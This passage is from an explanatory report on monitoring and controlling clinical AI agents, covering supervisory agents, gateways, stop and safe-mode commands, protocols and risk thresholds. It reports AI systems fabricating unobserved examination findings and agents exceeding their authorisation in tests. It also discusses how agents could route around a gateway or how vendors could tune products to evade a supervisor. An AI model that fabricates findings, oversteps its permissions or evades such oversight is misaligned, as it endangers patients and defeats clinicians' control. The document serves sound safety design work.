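With results from all four models pooled, the orchestrated design answered 90.6% correctly in batches of five and 65.3% in batches of 80, while the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored between 91.4% and 96% at every batch size when it worked through an orchestrator, but its accuracy as a single agent fell from 96% to 33.9%.

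The single agent also used far more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which suppliers usually charge for. At 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used about 3.9 million tokens as a single agent (roughly 49,000 per task) and 60,000 with an orchestrator (roughly 750 per task).

Orchestration was slower for small batches. With GPT-4.1-mini, it took about three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but a little over a third as long for 80. The ratios are safer to use than the published times, which may contain a unit error because they would mean that five short tasks took nearly three hours.

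Klang and colleagues suggest that the workers did better because each one read only the text relevant to its own task. But the comparison favours orchestration because the experiment didn't test a simple alternative. A clinic with 80 patients could run a single agent 80 times, once per patient. The two weaker models also failed to return an answer in the required format for some large single-agent batches, which may account for part of the drop.

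The experiment tested the division of labour, not safety supervision. The orchestrator chose tools, sent out tasks and merged replies, but it was not assigned to find dangerous answers and had no order to block. The dosing questions supplied the numbers and asked for a calculation, whereas the second patient's problem is a correct rule applied to an old number. The team also used curated data and did not test clinical decisions. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* says the researchers plan to test the design in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

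The result suggests that a supervisory agent should check each proposal separately. If it read a day's 200 proposals in one prompt, it could lose accuracy as the single agent did. Separate checks also make errors easier to trace. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, pointed out that the orchestrated system logs which tool a worker called, what the tool returned and how the system assembled the answer.

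Other studies have found smaller benefits from using several agents. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which clinical agents improved accuracy by 0.5–8.9%, which was not statistically significant, while using 10 to 100 times as many tokens and taking two to three times as long. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested whether models could spot warning signs in written headache cases. Splitting the work among agents helped reliably only when the prompts also contained clinical guidelines, and the gains were largest for small and medium-sized models. A clinic using a large, recent model should therefore test whether it needs an orchestrator.

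### Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician

In Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, one agent corrects another during a video conversation with a patient. The "Talker" speaks with the patient while the "Planner" reasons in the background. According to *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), the Planner continuously monitors the conversation and verifies that the Talker stays within safe clinical boundaries.

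*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, describes a narrower job for the Planner. The Planner keeps track of the patient's symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the questions still to ask, and sends the Talker guidance. In one simulated visit, a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, confirmed having double vision. The Planner added the goal of inspecting the eyes, and the Talker paused its questions to inspect them. Later, the Planner kept an eye-movement test on the list of goals until the Talker had tested every direction of gaze.

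The Planner steers the Talker but does not act as a gate, so the patient hears the Talker's sentences without the Planner approving them first. In the study, the system had no access to health records or outside clinical tools, so it could not have changed a prescription.

Shah and colleagues tested the design in 120 simulated visits based on 20 scenarios. Ten resident physicians played the patients and scored each visit immediately afterwards. The AI co-clinician, the Talker without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a group of three primary care physicians each handled 30 visits. The residents knew whether they were talking to a human physician or an AI system, but not which AI system.

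| Average score on the case-specific checklist (%) | Talker alone | Talker with Planner | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 25 | 69 | 85 |
| Asking about warning signs | 18 | 67 | 87 |
| Choosing how urgently the patient needs care | 57 | 92 | 92 |
| Guiding a physical examination | 9 | 51 | 73 |

The Planner made a large difference. Without it, the residents reported quicker visits in which the Talker left most of the diagnostic work to in-person doctors. But the Talker is designed to reply quickly, so adding the Planner also gave the system more time for reasoning. A single agent using the same amount of computing might achieve some of the same gain. Shah and colleagues found during development that two agents balanced speed and reasoning better than one agent that could vary its effort, but the study itself did not include this comparison.

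The scores measure the quality of whole visits. Shah and colleagues did not count how often the Talker was about to give unsafe advice, how often the Planner detected this, or how often the Planner's guidance arrived in time. A health organisation would need these figures before relying on the Planner as a safety check.

The reviewers also found errors that the Planner had not prevented. The system sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. In a depression case, it failed to screen properly for self-harm. Shah and colleagues recommend that future agents label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. A supervisory agent could use such labels to check a claimed finding against the recording.

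A background agent can also lag behind the conversation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system, AMIE (Video), in which a third agent watches and listens for clinical signs. The system's Planner updates at most once every 10 seconds, and its Talker answers from the state the Planner last saved. To limit the resulting mismatch, the Planner focuses on broad goals that change only occasionally, and the Talker has instructions for handling discrepancies.

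Clinicians who evaluated simulated visits rated AMIE (Video) as good as or better than primary care physicians in history-taking, diagnosis and management. The short lag may therefore be acceptable in conversation, where the Talker can correct itself in its next sentence. But ten seconds is long enough for software to send a prescription to a pharmacy, so an agent that can prescribe needs a check that can block an order before it is sent.

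### Stanford's three stages

Stanford plans to build ADVOCATE's supervisory agent to run checks in three stages. ARPA-H describes these as outlier filtering, rule-based screening and a "deep-research auditing agent", each using more computation than the last.

An outlier filter flags cases that differ from the usual pattern, such as a dose far above the normal range or a patient unlike those in the test data. Rule-based screening checks a proposal against explicit limits, such as a ban on raising spironolactone when potassium is above 5.0. The auditing agent would presumably work like the "deep research" tools that AI companies already sell, which search many sources over several minutes and write a report with references. It could read old notes, look for outside test results and check the clinical agent's reasoning against guidelines.

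ARPA-H adds that the pipeline will produce an inspectable rationale for each claim. A clinician might see the claim "potassium is normal" next to the test result and date that support it. In the second patient's case, the date would show that the result was a month old. Such a rationale is more useful than a general explanation of why the order seems safe, because the clinician can check the date against the record.

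The announcement gives no costs or error rates for the stages and doesn't specify how cases will move between them. The figures below are therefore invented, and they assume that each stage releases the cases it finds acceptable and sends the rest to the next.

| Stage | Changes received | Cost per change | Weekly cost | Serious errors received | Serious errors sent on or caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
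| Outlier filter | 1,000 | $0.01 | $10 | 30 | 24 sent on |
| Rule-based screening | 300 | $0.05 | $15 | 24 | 21 sent on |
| Auditing agent | 60 | $2.00 | $120 | 21 | 20 caught |

The staged check costs $145 a week, while sending all 1,000 changes to the auditing agent would cost $2,000. Most patients also get an answer almost immediately, because only 60 changes wait for the slow audit.

The auditing agent catches 20 of the 21 errors it receives, but the clinic still misses 10 of the week's 30. The auditing agent never receives nine of those 10, because the outlier filter releases six and the rules release three. Even a perfect auditing agent would raise the number caught only from 20 to 21.

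The second patient's order could easily be among the six. A move from 25 to 50 milligrams is an ordinary step, and the EHR shows a normal potassium result, so nothing about the order would trigger an outlier filter that compares it with past ones. The auditing agent might have searched for outside laboratory results and found the potassium of 5.8, but the order never reaches it.

To reduce this risk, the clinic could send every increase in a potassium-raising drug straight to the auditing agent, however ordinary the order looks. If there were 150 of these a week, auditing them would cost at most $300. The clinic could also tell the filter when results are missing or old, so that a month-old potassium value counts as unusual. Running the rules on every change would add $35 a week and ensure that every order was checked against the firm safety limits.

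Atman Health plans to record a hazard classification with each of its agent's recommendations, using the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. The supervisory agent should decide for itself which cases need an audit, or use a fixed list of actions that the clinic has chosen, rather than rely on this classification to select them. A classification that depends on the patient's results could be wrong for the same reason as the recommendation.

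The clinic could also audit a random sample of the changes the filter releases, to see how many errors it misses. Auditing 5% of the 700 changes released each week would add 35 audits and $70 a week. With six errors among the 700, the sample would find about one every three or four weeks. That is too few to protect patients directly, but over several months it would give the clinic a rough estimate of the miss rate.

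The saving may not justify the missed errors. If the auditing agent performed equally well on every change, auditing all 1,000 changes would catch between eight and nine more serious errors a week for an extra $1,855, or a little over $200 per error. Many clinics would pay that to prevent a serious error, though they would also have to deal with more false alarms. Staging makes more financial sense when the supervisory agent also has to check every message between the clinical agent and its patients. At 50,000 messages a week, full audits would cost $100,000 a week.

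### How independent the supervisor should be

ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to be independent of the clinical agent. That could mean it uses a different model, gets its data from a different source or comes from a different developer. Each form of independence prevents different failures.

The second patient's case depends mainly on data. A supervisory agent with a different model would still release the order if it read only the potassium value that the clinical agent supplied. It needs its own access to the EHR and, where possible, to outside laboratories, which means building and securing another data connection. The two agents may also read the record at different moments and disagree over changes that don't matter, so the clinic would have to sort out the false alarms. Even with its own access, the supervisory agent can't find a result that the outside laboratory keeps only on paper.

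If both agents were trained on records from a hospital where clinicians often raised doses without a recent blood test, both could treat that habit as normal. Records from another hospital would help only if clinicians there did not do the same.

Running the supervisor on a different model helps when the clinical agent has the right information but misreads it. Suppose a discharge letter says that the hospital stopped spironolactone, but the clinical agent concludes that the patient still takes it. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistake. Another company's model may read the letter correctly, although companies train their models on much of the same public text. The benefit depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases, which the clinic has to measure.

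If the clinical agent uses the most capable model available, requiring a different model for the supervisor could also mean that the supervisor notices less. The Talker and Planner in the AI co-clinician both use Google's Gemini models, and the Planner still improved the visits greatly. A second agent with more time and a different task can evidently be valuable even when the models are related, although this experiment didn't measure how many errors they shared.

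Building the two agents on different kinds of system separates them more than giving them different language models. An auditing agent that uses a language model should have different weaknesses from Atman's rule-based engine, though it could misread the same letter as the language model that supplies the engine's input. Rule-based screening would add less protection here, because its rules would probably draw on the same clinical guidelines as Atman's engine.

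The main argument for using a different developer for the supervisor is that a company selling both agents has an incentive to make its supervisor lenient. Each action the supervisor holds makes the clinical agent look less capable and creates work for the customer. ADVOCATE's rules allowed one organisation to bid for both agents, but ARPA-H said in its answers to bidders that the two proposals had to be separate and technically independent.

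Although the developers are separate, ARPA-H expects them to work closely on technical interfaces, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. The interfaces need joint work, but shared benchmarks carry a risk. If the companies adjust their clinical agents to pass the same tests that Stanford uses to build the supervisor, the clinical agents and the supervisor may all perform well on those tests but miss the same dangers outside them. The independent evaluator, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, could reduce this risk by keeping some test cases secret from all the teams.

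Making the supervisory agent's code open source raises a similar problem. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich called the supervisory agent the harder part of the project and said it would be "really nice" if it were open source, although ARPA-H does not require this. He expects the clinical agents to be proprietary. Health organisations could check an open-source supervisor for flaws before using it, but the makers of clinical agents could also run it privately and adjust their products until it stopped flagging errors, without necessarily fixing them. A health organisation could publish or share the code but keep its own test cases private.

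For medicine changes, giving the supervisor independent access to data should probably come first, because even an excellent model can't correct for a test result it never receives. A clinic that buys both agents from one company can still require this access and keep control of the supervisor's settings and tests.

Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee that the agents use different models. Updoc is working with OpenAI, and ARPA-H's announcement does not name the model that Stanford will use. If Stanford also chose one from OpenAI, both teams' agents could depend on the same model. Health organisations should ask both suppliers which models they use and require notice before changing them.

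## Building the interface for monitoring, control and stopping

The supervisory agent monitors and controls the clinical agent through a common interface, an agreed set of messages and commands. The clinical agent sends its proposed actions to the supervisory agent, which sends back commands. The supervisory agent can't easily check what the messages leave out, and a command has no effect unless software carries it out.

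Here that software is a gateway, an ordinary program between the two agents and the EHR. It holds the only login that can place the clinical agent's orders.

### One held dose increase, field by field

At 9:00 on 12 May, the invented clinic's clinical agent proposes to double the second patient's spironolactone. It sends this message to the gateway and the supervisory agent:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
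|---|---|---|
| Proposal number | 0417 | Ties every later message to this proposal |
| Action | Spironolactone: change from 25 mg to 50 mg once a day | States the full new dose, so a repeated message can't raise it twice |
| Patient data used | Potassium 4.6 and normal kidney function, both sampled 14 April; home blood pressure 118/72, 11 May | Gives each value a date |
| Places searched | The clinic's EHR only | Shows where the agent did not look |
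| Stated reasons | Symptoms persist; dose below target; potassium below 5.0 | Gives the supervisory agent claims to check |
| Uncertainty | Potassium result is 28 days old; estimated chance that the change is sound, 94% | Shows what is weak or missing |
| Software version | Clinical agent 2.3, rule set 118, and the language model's version | Links errors to updates |
| Expiry | 9:10 | Prevents a late release |

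The supervisory agent searches the outside laboratory's records through its own connection and finds yesterday's potassium of 5.8. It replies:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal number | 0417 |
| Command | Hold the order and send the case to a clinician |
| Evidence | Potassium 5.8, sampled 11 May, with a link to the laboratory report |
| Recipient and deadline | Heart-failure clinician on duty, by 10:00 |
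| Permission change | No increase in any potassium-raising medicine for this patient until a clinician lifts the limit |
| Software version | Supervisory agent 1.6 |

The gateway blocks the order and confirms that it has done so. It also has to block the message telling the patient about the new dose, because a patient with 25 mg tablets at home could take two.

The hold leaves the patient on 25 mg a day, which may already be too much with a potassium of 5.8, so the reply names a clinician and sets a deadline. The clinician pauses the drug and orders a repeat test for the same day. The gateway then closes the proposal and sends the clinical agent the decision and the new result. Without them, the agent could make the same proposal again the next day.

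The 94% score in the first message was of little use because the clinical agent didn't have the outside result. The age of the potassium test was a better warning. A score of 94% is informative only after the clinic has checked that about 94 of every 100 proposals with that score are sound. Even then, it is only one input to the supervisory agent's own assessment.

The version number matters because both ADVOCATE agents must be able to receive remote updates. If errors begin on the day version 2.3 arrives, the clinic can withdraw that version.

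### The six commands

| Command | What the gateway does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Sends this exact order to the EHR, once | Normal operation |
| Hold | Keeps back the order and any related message to the patient | The patient's existing treatment |
| Send to a clinician | Gives the case and the evidence to a named person | The hold, until that person decides |
| Narrow permissions | Removes one kind of action, for one patient or for all | Every other delegated action |
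| Safe mode | Blocks everything except a short list of low-risk actions | Emergency alerts and tests already booked |
| Stop | Blocks every action, message and call by the clinical agent | Care by the human team |

The supervisory agent may use any of these commands, but only a person should be able to widen permissions or end a stop. Otherwise one faulty supervisory agent could undo the clinic's limits.

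*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, in which an AI agent runs a simulated emergency department using 17 tools. Five let it observe, for example by reading a patient's record, eight let it act, for example by ordering a medicine, and four are control tools. A clinic could give its supervisory agent only the observation and control tools, so that it could block a prescription but not write one.

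The clinic would have to build its own control tools. The ones in Asclepius start the simulation, advance its clock and handle interruptions such as a cardiac emergency, but none of them lets one agent stop another.

Asclepius also shows why a release must cover the final order. Its action tools translate ordinary clinical language into one of 6,888 catalogue entries. They use a list of abbreviations, then a search by meaning, and finally match the result against the options on screen. A translation error could turn a sound proposal into the wrong order. The supervisory agent should therefore check the catalogue entry, and the gateway should refuse any order that differs from the one released.

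### Enforcing permissions outside both agents

A clinic can't rely on written instructions to keep a clinical agent within its limits, because agents don't follow instructions reliably. Yuan and colleagues found that their agent followed its operating manual less closely as a simulated six-hour shift went on. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, during tests, their own agents had exceeded their authorisation and broken into other organisations' systems.

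A stop command sent only to the clinical agent relies on that agent to obey it. A gateway can block the agent's orders even if the agent ignores the command. This works only if the agent has no route around the gateway, such as a forgotten login to the scheduling system or a telephone line. An agent that can call patients can change their treatment by telling them to take two tablets, so the gateway has to control calls and messages as well as orders. Once a call has begun, the gateway may only be able to cut it off and alert a clinician.

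The gateway should also be separate from the supervisory agent, which can itself make mistakes. Suppose the supervisory agent releases a new prescription for spironolactone, which requires a clinician's approval under the clinic's list. The gateway checks the list, finds no approval and blocks the prescription. But the gateway applies only simple rules, so if the supervisory agent had missed the potassium of 5.8 and released proposal 0417, the gateway would have passed the order unless the clinic had also set a limit on the age of blood results.

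*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical version, in which hospital agents never message each other directly and instead communicate by writing to shared clinical documents. Each agent runs under its own restricted account, and the operating system controls which documents it may read or write, so even a misbehaving agent can't alter documents reserved for another. When a patient's agent detects an abnormal reading, for example, it adds an alert to the patient's record, and the system notifies the clinician's agent.

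A clinic could adapt this to supervision by letting the clinical agent write only proposals and the supervisory agent only commands. The gateway would place an order when a proposal had a matching release command.

Yang and colleagues give no test results for their proposal. Their design gives agents approved tools that connect to laboratory and pharmacy systems, and someone has to secure those connections, even though they argue that limiting agents to reading and writing files leaves no network connections or database logins to protect. File permissions also can't stop an agent that is allowed to write medicine orders from ordering the wrong dose. They leave the link to existing EHRs for later work, although an ADVOCATE agent would need that link from the start.

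### What the standards settle

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard format for exchanging health data. It defines where a laboratory result's value, unit and sampling date go, so agents from different makers can read a potassium result in the same way. It can also mark a medicine request as a proposal rather than an order. FHIR does not make an outside laboratory share its results, and it does not specify whether a 50 mg dose is safe.

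Many hospital systems still use an older format, HL7v2, and ARPA-H requires the clinical agent to handle both this and the newer one. By the end of Phase 1B, the agent must successfully process more than 97% of these records. If each of the invented clinic's 1,000 weekly changes produced one record, 30 would fail each week at a 97% success rate. The interface therefore needs separate codes for "no result exists" and "the result did not arrive". Otherwise, the agent may conclude from a failed transfer that the patient has had no recent test.

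The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI agent finds and uses software tools, such as one that searches blood results. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. The July 2026 version made substantial changes, several of which affect supervision.

According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026), every request now carries all the information needed to process it, including the protocol version, so any copy of a server can answer. For slow jobs, an optional extension lets the server reply with a reference number, which the client (the program that made the request) can use to check progress or cancel the job. This would suit a supervisory agent whose audit takes several minutes.

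A server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then resends the request with the answer. A clinic could use this for approvals, but it would have to make sure that a clinician, not the clinical agent, supplied the answer.

Another change is that a server may now send a client a request only while processing one from that client. If a clinic set up its supervisory agent as a server that the clinical agent consults before each action, the supervisory agent could not send a request to stop the clinical agent between consultations. It is safer to make the gateway the server and give it a stop tool that the supervisory agent can call at any time.

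MCP also lets a gateway route or block requests by tool name without reading their contents. The gateway can block every medicine order this way, but it has to read the full request to find the dose.

Agent-to-agent protocols, of which Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main example, cover communication between whole agents. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A, an agent publishes a card listing its abilities, receives tasks, exchanges messages about each task and returns the finished product. The protocol includes a command to cancel a task. An earlier version from Google required the receiving agent to authenticate every request, which helps establish that a stop command came from the real supervisory agent.

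However, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This suits companies that want to protect their products, but a supervisory agent needs to know, for example, which potassium result the clinical agent used. The developers would have to add compulsory fields to A2A's messages for the patient data, reasons and uncertainty.

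Cancelling a task is also different from undoing it. Implementation notes by the developer madbomber explain that A2A cannot cancel a finished task, such as sending a prescription to the pharmacy.

### What ADVOCATE requires and leaves open

ARPA-H wants the teams building the supervisory and clinical agents to develop an open-source "Remote Monitoring & Control" protocol together. The protocol must let the supervisory agent follow the clinical agent's reasoning across a whole conversation, take direct control of it while it is running, and change its operating settings. It must also track patient outcomes and operational measures automatically. Because the protocol is open source, makers of other agents could adopt it even if ADVOCATE's clinical agents remain proprietary.

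Communication between the agents must take less than 100 milliseconds. The supervisory agent has a separate response-time target of under three seconds in Phase 1A and under one second in Phase 1B. Stanford's planned auditing agent will probably need longer than that for a thorough search. The supervisory agent could reply within a second that it is holding the order during an audit, then send its decision later. ARPA-H's table doesn't specify whether a provisional reply meets the target.

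The original call defined technical independence as the ability to connect each agent to another team's agent without changing it. Any health organisation could test for this before buying a supervisor, by connecting it to a second maker's clinical agent and checking whether the supplier has to rewrite anything.

ARPA-H prescribes much less about the contents of the messages. The original call names FHIR and HL7v2 for the clinical agent and MCP for the supervisory agent. Teams must use an existing standard where one meets the need and extend it where it meets only part of the need. In its answers to bidders, ARPA-H left them to recommend the data models, software connections and orchestration tools, and did not require a particular formal method for showing that the system is safe.

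The call does not specify a version of MCP, and the July release is incompatible with earlier ones in several ways, so the teams will need to agree on a version and test each upgrade. The interface will also have to work with at least two EHR products, because Duke plans to test the agents on both Epic and Oracle systems.

ARPA-H lists access controls and audit logs among the clinical agent's own functions. Health systems will have to decide whether to enforce permissions separately from the agent as well.

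### When messages fail

If the connection to the supervisory agent breaks, the gateway should refuse new medicine changes, as it would if the supervisory agent had failed. When the connection returns, the gateway may have received the same order twice, because the clinical agent got no confirmation the first time and sent it again. The gateway can recognise the duplicate by its proposal number. But MCP now allows any copy of a server to handle a repeated request, so all copies of the gateway must share one list of processed proposals.

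A late reply is dangerous because the patient's condition may have changed. Suppose the supervisory agent releases an order at 9:08, but a network fault delays the message until 9:40, and a new potassium result arrives in between. The gateway rejects the late release because the proposal has passed its expiry time, and the clinical agent can then submit a new proposal with current data. If a hold arrives after the order has gone out, the gateway should alert a person to withdraw the prescription.

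A potassium result from last month can be mistaken for a new one if the clinical agent downloaded it this morning. MCP's new labels make this mistake easier because they show how long a downloaded copy stays valid, not how old the test is. The gateway should therefore calculate a result's age from the date of the blood sample.

A proposal with missing reasons should be rejected as "incomplete", so that staff don't confuse a software fault with a dangerous proposal. The clinic can require each reason to include a link to the specific result behind it, which the supervisory agent can open. Requiring only text isn't enough, since a language model can always produce a plausible sentence. Emergency alerts should go through even if every other field is blank.

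Commands can also conflict. A clinician may hold an order just as the supervisory agent releases it, or Updoc's built-in rules may block a change that Stanford's supervisor accepts. For dose increases, the gateway can follow the stricter command until a clinician decides. That rule is unsafe for dose reductions because holding one leaves the patient on the higher dose, so a disputed reduction should go to a clinician at once.

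Numbering commands in sequence prevents an old release from overriding a newer stop. Yang and colleagues use a similar counter for changes to shared documents, but acknowledge that they have not specified what happens when two agents write to the same document at once. A gateway avoids part of this problem by processing each patient's commands one at a time.

### The audit log

The gateway should write the main audit log, since it receives every proposal and command and carries out the result. For proposal 0417, the log would contain both messages, the time of each, the clinician's decision and confirmation that no order reached the EHR. It should also include copies of the data as they stood at 9:00. If the clinic later imports the outside result into the EHR, an investigator who sees only the current record might conclude that the clinical agent ignored that result.

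Neither agent should be able to edit the log. Yang and colleagues propose a file that agents can only add to, and suggest linking the entries with hashes, short codes calculated from their contents. Each entry includes the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. The chain does not reveal actions that were never logged, so the clinic should regularly compare the log with the orders in the EHR. An order with no log entry means the clinical agent has a route around the gateway.

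The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the labels that let an investigator follow one request through several systems. The project has also begun to retire MCP's logging feature. Its developers say the feature will keep working for at least twelve months but advise against using it in new systems. A clinic needs its own log in any case, however long the law requires it to keep one.

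### Stopping the agent without stopping care

ARPA-H requires a safe mode, but its requirements for the two agents don't define what that mode allows, who takes over the patients' care or what must happen before a restart. Each health system will need to decide these points before the first patient enrols.

Stopping a clinical agent prevents it from making new errors, but its patients' treatment continues. A patient who started a higher dose of spironolactone yesterday will keep taking it. Clinics commonly repeat potassium and kidney function tests about one week and four weeks after such an increase, but the agent that would have arranged them has been stopped.

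If the invented clinic increased potassium-raising drugs 150 times a week, each time for a different patient, a stop would leave 600 patients with at least one test outstanding. About 300 of those tests would fall due in the following week.

Safe mode should therefore keep existing tests and appointments, block new medicine changes, and send any report of new symptoms straight to a person. What else it allows depends on the fault. If the connection is lost, the clinical agent could still send approved reminders. If the agent's reasoning has deteriorated, ordinary scheduling software should send them instead, and patients who call should reach a human or a fixed message that tells them how to get urgent help.

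The clinic has to name the human team in advance, with a telephone number, a deputy and cover for nights and weekends. The team must confirm that it has accepted the handover. Until it does, the gateway should keep alerting people further up the list.

The team also needs a handover list. If the clinic stopped its agent on the morning of 13 May, the top of the list might look like this:

| Patient | Unfinished care | Next step |
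|---|---|---|
| Fourth patient | Reported new breathlessness at 7:40; no reply sent | Call immediately |
| Second patient | Spironolactone paused after a potassium of 5.8; repeat result due | Read the result this morning |
| Third patient | Stopped an ACE inhibitor yesterday to switch to sacubitril-valsartan | Decide today when the new drug starts |
| First patient | Spironolactone raised to 50 mg yesterday | Confirm the blood test on 19 May |

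The third patient has to wait at least 36 hours between the two drugs, because taking them too close together can cause dangerous swelling. Stopping the agent during that gap leaves the patient on neither drug, which is easy to overlook because no error appears. The list should therefore include treatment plans that the agent has started but not finished.

Ordinary software should compile the handover list from the EHR and the audit log, because the clinical agent may have stopped due to faulty reasoning and its own account could be unreliable. Updating the list every hour and storing a copy outside the system would let the team use it even if the whole system failed.

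Stopping everything is sometimes unnecessary. If the errors come only from spironolactone increases, the clinic can restrict the agent's permission to make them and let it continue with beta-blockers. If nobody knows the cause, a full stop is safer.

Restarting also needs a rule, because a team with 300 extra blood tests to arrange will want the agent back quickly. A named clinician and a technical lead should both approve the restart, after they have found the cause and run the corrected agent on the cases that triggered the stop. The gateway should cancel every proposal left from before the stop. The clinical agent must then reread each patient's record, because the human team will have changed some treatments during the stop, and an agent working from its old plan could raise the second patient's spironolactone again.

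The clinic can then restore the agent's permissions in steps, starting with appointments and requiring approval for every medicine change. Patients should stay on the human team's list until the agent has taken over their outstanding tests and a team member has checked the transfer.

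## Turning organisational objectives into control settings

A supervisory agent cannot apply an objective such as "fewer hospital admissions" directly to a particular dose change. Somebody has to turn the objective into control settings, which are the rules, limits, thresholds and priorities that the software enforces. The same objective can lead to very different settings, some of which change how much risk patients face.

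### Five kinds of setting

| Kind of setting | Example at the invented clinic | Objective behind it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | The agent may never tell a patient that new breathlessness is harmless | Patient safety | Minor complaints take up clinicians' time |
| Limit | No spironolactone increase if potassium is above 5.0 or the result is more than seven days old | Fewer admissions for high potassium | Patients who struggle to get blood tests miss out on treatment |
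| Escalation threshold | A clinician reviews any change with more than a 1% chance of being a serious error | Good use of clinicians' time | The risk estimates are too low |
| Priority order | Clinicians review disputed dose reductions before dose increases | Short waits where waiting is dangerous | Cases at the bottom of the list wait indefinitely |
| Workload budget | Clinicians review at most 100 changes a week | Less work for clinicians | Risky changes go through once the budget runs out |

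A clinic that wants to save clinicians' time could cap the number of reviews, raise the escalation threshold, or have the agent combine a patient's proposed changes into one review. All three reduce the workload, but combining changes need not let more errors through, so the clinic should try that first.

### Safety limits as constraints

Suppose the clinic gave the supervisory agent a single score to maximise. Completing a dose increase earns 300 points, and raising spironolactone when potassium is above 5.0 loses 500. Too few patients then reach their target doses, so managers double the reward to 600. Raising spironolactone at a potassium of 5.8 now earns a net 100 points. Nobody decided to allow this, and the person who changed the reward may not have known about the potassium penalty.

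If the potassium rule is a constraint, the supervisory agent rejects every option that breaks it and uses the score only to choose among the rest. Managers can then raise the reward by any amount without creating an exception to the rule.

A single score also makes mistakes in risk estimates more harmful. An agent that compares several doses and picks the one with the best score tends to pick a dose whose danger it has underestimated, because an underestimate improves the score. A limit based on a measured value, such as potassium, is less exposed to this problem.

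A constraint still contains a trade-off. With a potassium limit of 5.0 instead of 5.5, some patients miss a dose they would have tolerated, and too strict a limit would repeat the excessive caution that Bellicini warned about. But clinicians make this trade-off when they choose the limit, using evidence about potassium, and the limit doesn't change with the budget.

Constraints can't settle every case. A rule that the agent must never release a serious error would stop it from releasing anything, because every proposal carries some risk. For proposals that meet the constraints, the clinic still has to decide how much risk justifies a clinician's time.

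### Deriving the escalation threshold

The supervisory agent estimates the probability, p, that a proposal is a serious error. The clinic can then release the proposal or escalate it, and the better choice depends on four quantities:

- c, the cost of a review
- d, the cost of delaying the change
- r, the share of serious errors that a reviewer catches
- L, the average loss from a serious error that reaches a patient

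Releasing the proposal has an expected cost of pL. Escalating it costs c + d, plus p(1 − r)L for the errors that the reviewer misses. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

c + d + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides gives c + d < prL. The clinic should escalate any proposal whose risk is above:

p* = (c + d) / (rL)

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs $20, the delay costs another $12, reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, and the average loss from a serious error is $4,000. The threshold for review is then a 1% probability of serious error ($32 divided by $3,200).

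Many serious errors would do no lasting harm, for instance because a blood test reveals the problem in time, so the average loss per error could be only $4,000. That would be the average if one in 50 released errors injured a patient and the clinic valued the average injury at $200,000.

Clinicians who dislike putting a price on injury can express the same judgement as a number of reviews. Dividing L by c + d gives 125, so at this threshold the clinic is willing to carry out up to 125 reviews to catch one serious error.

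The threshold is lower than the clinic's overall error rate of 3%, so if the supervisory agent couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones and gave them all a risk of 3%, clinicians would have to review all 1,000 each week. The clinic saves work only if the agent can reliably identify proposals that are safer than average. The agent would also fail to protect the second patient if it missed the outside potassium result and estimated the risk at 0.5%.

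The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by rejecting a sound change. If reviewers rejected 5% of sound changes, at a cost of $200 each, the threshold would rise to about 1.3%.

The clinic also needs different thresholds for different actions. With the other values unchanged, a loss of $16,000 for wrongly starting a potassium-raising drug would give a threshold of 0.25%. A loss of $100 for wrongly moving a routine appointment would give 40%.

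### How a staffing aim can change the tolerated risk

Suppose two clinicians leave and the clinic doesn't replace them. Its managers now set the cost of a ten-minute review at $84, the value of the other work a clinician gives up to do it. The threshold rises to $96 divided by $3,200, or 3%, so the staffing aim has tripled the tolerated risk even though no one changed a safety rule.

The effect on patients depends on how the risk estimates are spread. In this invented week, the estimates are accurate:

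| Estimated risk | Proposals | Serious errors among them | With a 1% threshold | With a 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 700 | 3.5 | Release | Release |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | Review | Release |
| 22.5% | 100 | 22.5 | Review | Review |

The higher threshold cuts reviews from 300 to 100. It also increases the serious errors reaching patients from 8.8 to 12 a week, or about 166 more a year, after allowing for the errors that reviewers miss.

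A workload budget can have the same effect without anyone setting a price for reviews. If the clinic allows 100 reviews a week and uses them on the riskiest proposals, the 200 proposals with a 2% risk go through unreviewed. In this example, that is equivalent to pricing a review at more than $52.

The arithmetic is sound if ten minutes of a clinician's time would do $84 worth of good elsewhere. However, the clinic may have created the shortage by not replacing staff, and patients would have no way of knowing that the clinic had raised their risk.

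To prevent this, the clinic can set a ceiling of 1% on the threshold for medicine changes. When clinicians are short of time, the clinic must then add clinicians or reduce what the agent does. Another 200 reviews a week would take about 33 hours. With no extra staff, the clinic would have to cut the agent's proposals from 1,000 a week to about 333, and some patients would wait longer for treatment.

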